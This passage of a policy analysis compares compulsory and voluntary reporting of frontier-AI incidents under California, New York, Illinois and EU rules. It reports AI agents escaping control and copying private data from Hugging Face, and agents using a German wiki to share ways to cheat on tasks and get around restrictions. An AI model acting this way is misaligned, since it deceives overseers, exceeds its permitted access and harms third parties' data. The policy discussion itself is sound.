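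Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk start when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype not intended for release. The argument that the Act doesn't apply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol because it was publicly available. OpenAI says agents running on it copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Commission could therefore ask about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach even if the internal model fell outside the Act.

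### The German wiki and "without undue delay"

OpenAI did file an incident report with the EU about a different event. In May 2026, its agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this for Reuters on September 4, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions.

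Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in its report on that breach. That is a reasonable basis for leaving it out of that report, but the case shows that a company can publish a long and candid report on one incident while the public knows nothing about another.

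OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on September 5. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the company had sent a report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Regnier did not say when it had arrived.

Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company reported "without undue delay". The long gap since May doesn't show that the report was late, because the deadlines in the Code of Practice start when the provider learns of an incident, not when it happens. Suppose "weeks" means two and OpenAI learned of the incident on August 21. The Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have passed on August 26, and its 15-day deadline for serious harm to property or fundamental rights on September 5. A report sent on August 25 would have met both deadlines,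 while one sent on September 7 would have missed both. If OpenAI learned of the incident in early August, even a report sent on August 25 would have missed the five-day deadline.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident or did so as a precaution. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applies. One security researcher told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which provision the report was meant to satisfy, or whether the agents ran on a released model.

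The Commission received a document about the wiki, while Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Regnier said incident reports had to be precise about the measures a company aims to take, which California does not ask about.

### Cryptographic weaknesses found before any attack

Voluntary sharing seems to have worked better in December. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before telling the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

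The incident-reporting laws almost certainly did not require this disclosure. No model had deceived its developer or escaped control, and nobody had been harmed. California's definition of catastrophic risk probably doesn't cover the discovery either, because the models found weaknesses that people might exploit but did not carry out an attack themselves. The EU would expect a Model Report to cover offensive cyber capabilities, but only when a company was about to put the model on the market.

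The information also reached officials who could use it. The US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A state emergency office would have found the mathematics much harder to judge.

But this was an easy case for voluntary sharing, because the discovery made the companies look capable and responsible, and they depend on secure cryptography themselves. A company that has just lost control of its agents has more to lose by telling the government. The public statement also omits how long either company waited before approaching officials.

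### A hypothetical biological-weapon finding

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, when all three state laws are in force, a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Nobody has misused the model, and it has not deceived anyone. Developers run such tests to find this sort of result.

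| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The test produces the result on March 1 | No incident report | No serious-incident report |
| The next quarterly summary falls due, by about the end of May | The company includes the result if it assesses it as a risk from internal use | No equivalent summary |
| The company releases the model | Public summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment, possibly with redactions | Model Report to the AI Office before release |
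| The company shelves the model | Internal-use summaries only | No Model Report |
| After release, someone uses the model's help and one person dies | Probably no incident report | Initial report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement |

The finding concerns one of the dangers listed in the state laws, but it doesn't trigger any of their deadlines for reporting incidents. The quarterly summary is the states' best chance of learning about it before release. The company could still argue that the result doesn't belong in a summary about internal use, because the danger comes from outsiders who might use the model after release. That argument is rather weak if an employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal it, but the laws don't clearly rule it out.

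New York's office could narrow this gap by adding reporting requirements, and from 2028 Illinois's auditors could examine how the company handled such a finding. In California, the company could stay silent for now, as long as it did not mislead the public about the danger.

The EU would probably get the fullest document, the Model Report, but its deadline depends on the release date, which the company controls. The earlier notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold does not have to mention the test result.

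On March 1, the company could report the problem by phone to the federal center that tests frontier models, though no law examined here would require it to. If the center was already evaluating the model under a voluntary agreement, its testers might find the problem first.

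## The arguments for compulsion and for voluntary sharing

### The case for compulsion

The case for compelling developers to report has four premises:

- Developers know more about the dangers of their models than governments do.
- They have reasons to keep some of what they know to themselves.
- A legal duty with a penalty changes what they report.
- Governments can use what they receive.

Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than governments do. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to widen because developers will use their most capable models internally, perhaps with fewer safeguards, while releasing weaker ones to the public. Government specialists know more than developers about some things, such as which details of a weapon design are dangerous, and that is a reason to show them the test results.

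Whether companies withhold information is more debatable. The experts whom Governor Newsom convened drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that passage in September 2025. The comparison is a bit unfair to AI companies, since several publish long accounts of what their models do wrong. In a letter that the committee reprinted, Anthropic gave a more modest reason for supporting SB 53. It warned that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

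Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience fits this, as it faced subpoenas, a European information request and a lawsuit within four months of disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach. A rival that didn't disclose a similar incident would have avoided these, at least until someone found out. The example is imperfect because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

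Companies have little reason to hide flattering news, such as the cryptography discovery. The premise that they withhold information is therefore true mainly of embarrassing information, which is the kind a government most needs help getting.

There is less evidence that a legal duty changes what companies report. California's incident reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't compare reporting before and after the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The fine is small, and a company that hides an incident well may never pay it.

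Still, a legal duty to disclose probably affects companies' behavior more than one would expect from the size of the fine. It turns silence from a business decision into lawbreaking that several people inside the company would have to go along with. A duty also gives employees a clear violation to report, and SB 53 protects those who report violations of its disclosure rules.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay within a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. States often lack the resources and expertise to judge national-security risks. California has some expertise, since Michael Chen, who helped Ziosi and the Carnegie co-authors write their report on SB 53, now works at Cal OES. But the federal testers best placed to judge a dangerous result depend on voluntary agreements, while state offices have the legal right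 to receive reports.

Some uses of this information require less expertise. Lawmakers who disagree about how dangerous AI is could learn a lot from the number and kinds of incidents alone, even if nobody at the agency could have prevented any of them.

### The case for voluntary channels

Supporters of voluntary sharing can argue that it produces more candid information. A company that fears a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report, and they will include little beyond what the statute requires. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach and federal testers' access to unreleased models are good examples of candid voluntary sharing.

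The best reply is that under voluntary sharing, the company decides how candid to be. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about far more losses of control than it had disclosed publicly. A company required to file a short report can also still volunteer more. A subtler worry is that lawyers will discourage frank conversations with federal testers, because those conversations could later show when the company discovered an incident. That seems plausible, and confidentiality rules would only partly fix it.

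Voluntary sharing can also be faster, because an engineer can call an official during an incident without first working out whether it meets a legal definition. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained in 2025 that a company might not know all the facts within SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. They opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

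But a deadline doesn't stop companies from reporting earlier. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the incident. SB 53 already comes close to the first step, since it requires only a short statement that the company can amend later. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. The associations also wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. That would be reasonable for a missing date, but it could let a company hide an incident and report it only once caught.

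Another argument is that legal definitions become outdated, whereas a testing agreement can shift to whatever concerns the two sides at the time. The three associations cited DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* mostly praises SB 53's reliance on disclosure and incident reporting, but also raises concerns about the definition of a frontier model. The Hugging Face breach supports the argument better than either of these, because SB 53 was only six months old at the time and arguably already out of date.

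The usual answer is to let an agency update the definitions. California's expert group wanted policymakers to be able to change the metrics as well as the threshold values, but the Legislature provided only for annual recommendations. The associations' complaint about company size is also weaker for incident reports, because smaller frontier developers must file them too.

Collecting sensitive information in one place also creates a security risk. The associations warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the internal-use summaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict these reports to staff who need to know their contents, but hackers break into government systems fairly often. It would be safer not to collect the most dangerous details, because an official can learn that a model gives expert help with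 a pathogen without receiving the protocol. Voluntary sharing carries the same risk, since volunteered secrets on a federal computer are just as attractive to spies.

Companies also object to overlapping state rules. OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety. CSIS notes that the federal government, worried about overregulation, has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In June 2026 the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected to the Illinois bill's audits in particular, arguing that the infrastructure to support them did not exist.

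For incident reports, the patchwork of state laws is not very bad so far. California, New York and Illinois define an incident identically, so from 2027 a developer could write one report and send it to four offices within 72 hours. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government. Anthropic preferred federal rules in its letter but said AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached consensus. The patchwork argument supports having a single rule, which could be compulsory.

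Perhaps the most serious objection is that a duty to report incidents once they are discovered gives companies a reason not to look for them. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies have an incentive to skip risk assessments or do them badly if the law sets no minimum standard.

One proposal would set minimum requirements and let companies anonymize and combine reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. SB 53's frameworks are a weak substitute for these requirements because the companies write the frameworks themselves. Companies do have other reasons to look for incidents, since an undetected escape can ruin an expensive training run or harm a customer. Voluntary sharing doesn't remove the incentive not to look either, because a company can't be embarrassed by an incident it never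 noticed.

### OpenAI's change of position

Press accounts describe OpenAI as a former opponent of SB 53, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it. But OpenAI is not on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents, and its best-known letter from that summer does not name the bill.

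On August 11, 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that national bodies could do testing that a state "simply cannot do". He was probably right about testing, but under his proposal a voluntary federal agreement would have satisfied a mandatory state law, and California might have received no incident reports.

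After SB 53 passed, OpenAI began promoting state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In a May 2026 Politico interview that Encode reposted, Lehane said the aim was for big states to "mirror each other". On June 2, the company proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

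On August 21, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

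The proposal may be too closely tailored to the Hugging Face breach. It might not cover a thief who copied a model's weights, or agents that disabled monitoring inside the company without touching anyone else's data. A monitoring requirement would also reduce a company's incentive not to look for incidents, but officials would learn of an incident only if the law also required the company to report what it found.

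Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements would push costs onto smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. His company sells AI control systems and might well gain from such rules, which makes his criticism a little more credible. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by limiting the new duties to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and few startups can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations anyway. The cost would fall mainly on rivals that can afford to train frontier models but have so far spent less than OpenAI on monitoring them, which makes the burden easier to justify.

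Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's account of its support for the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before it is released. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

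By September, OpenAI was supporting four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The company no longer argues that voluntary agreements are enough.

### Anthropic, Meta and Senator Wiener

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Its letter described the bill as formalizing practices that it and other labs already followed, and endorsed confidential summaries of internal-use risk. The position appears sincere, but it is also convenient, since a law that requires what a company already does adds little burden for that company and binds its competitors.

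Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. On incident reporting, his objection about scope has some merit, since the Code adds cybersecurity breaches. His objection about uncertainty is less convincing, because without the Code's deadlines Meta has to guess what "without undue delay" means in the Act.

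In his statement to the Assembly committee, Senator Wiener presented SB 53 as a limited measure that covered "carefully defined" incidents and would show that safety "does not stifle success". Narrow definitions helped the bill pass, but the Hugging Face breach showed their drawback.

### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

American aviation uses both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. The board can then investigate and subpoena evidence. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection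 does not cover accidents or crimes.

This arrangement suggests that people can be required to report serious events and still be candid about smaller ones. It also helps that the reports go to NASA, which doesn't discipline pilots. But NASA's system mostly protects individuals, whereas a frontier AI report would usually come from a company with billions of dollars at stake. An AI agency would also struggle to conceal which developer had lost control of 700 agents, because there would be only five or six candidates, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots.

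Cybersecurity is a closer match. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to share threat information voluntarily by protecting them from liability. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes that the act did not require anyone to report incidents or ransom payments. Congress added a compulsory law in 2022, after the SolarWinds hack and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Critical infrastructure companies would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

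More than four years later, that duty is still not in force. The law left the details to a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which proposed one in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

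The voluntary scheme has been fragile too. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily that November. Three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew it before it expired again in December 2026 (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

Congress evidently concluded that the government was not learning enough about cyberattacks from voluntary sharing, but has not yet tested whether compulsion works better. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a hacked company is usually the victim of a crime, while an AI developer may be reporting its own failure. That probably makes voluntary reporting even less reliable for AI.

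### Proposed remedies

Arnold and Llerena would first remove the harm requirement for model theft and loss of control. More broadly, they would base reporting on what is most likely to change officials' understanding of risk, such as unexpected behavior, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. This would cover the Hugging Face breach without an argument about whether the agents were deceptive. A broad trigger could also produce many reports, given how often OpenAI apparently lost control of its agents in testing, so they would keep reports under the broad trigger simple and require more demanding ones only for a narrower set of incidents.

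Periodic reports would help with the volume of reporting. A company could tell officials about a stolen model at once and summarize minor sandbox escapes every quarter. METR has argued that regular reporting also saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release. The states already require quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, so the obvious improvement is to specify what these must contain, including dangerous capabilities the company has found in unreleased models.

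Confidentiality matters more as reports become more detailed, but secrecy can keep information from the people who need it. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials from sharing internal-use assessments, even though these may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They would let states share the assessments with capable federal agencies under clear protections. They also note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows confidentiality agreements with other countries, so American officials could learn from reports sent to the EU.

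Finally, they want agencies to have narrow powers to revise reporting rules, and powers to investigate details that nobody thought to ask about in advance. The delay over the 2022 cybersecurity law shows that companies may wait years before they have to report anything if a duty cannot start until an agency finishes its rule. Legislators would do better to put a basic duty in the statute, as the three states did, and let the agency amend it later.

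### The pending federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. As introduced, it would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Loss of control and unauthorized access to weights would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The original version would require little more detail than California does, give the department no power to demand documents, and displace state reporting laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It also covers two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE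 AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see some problems without waiting for a report.
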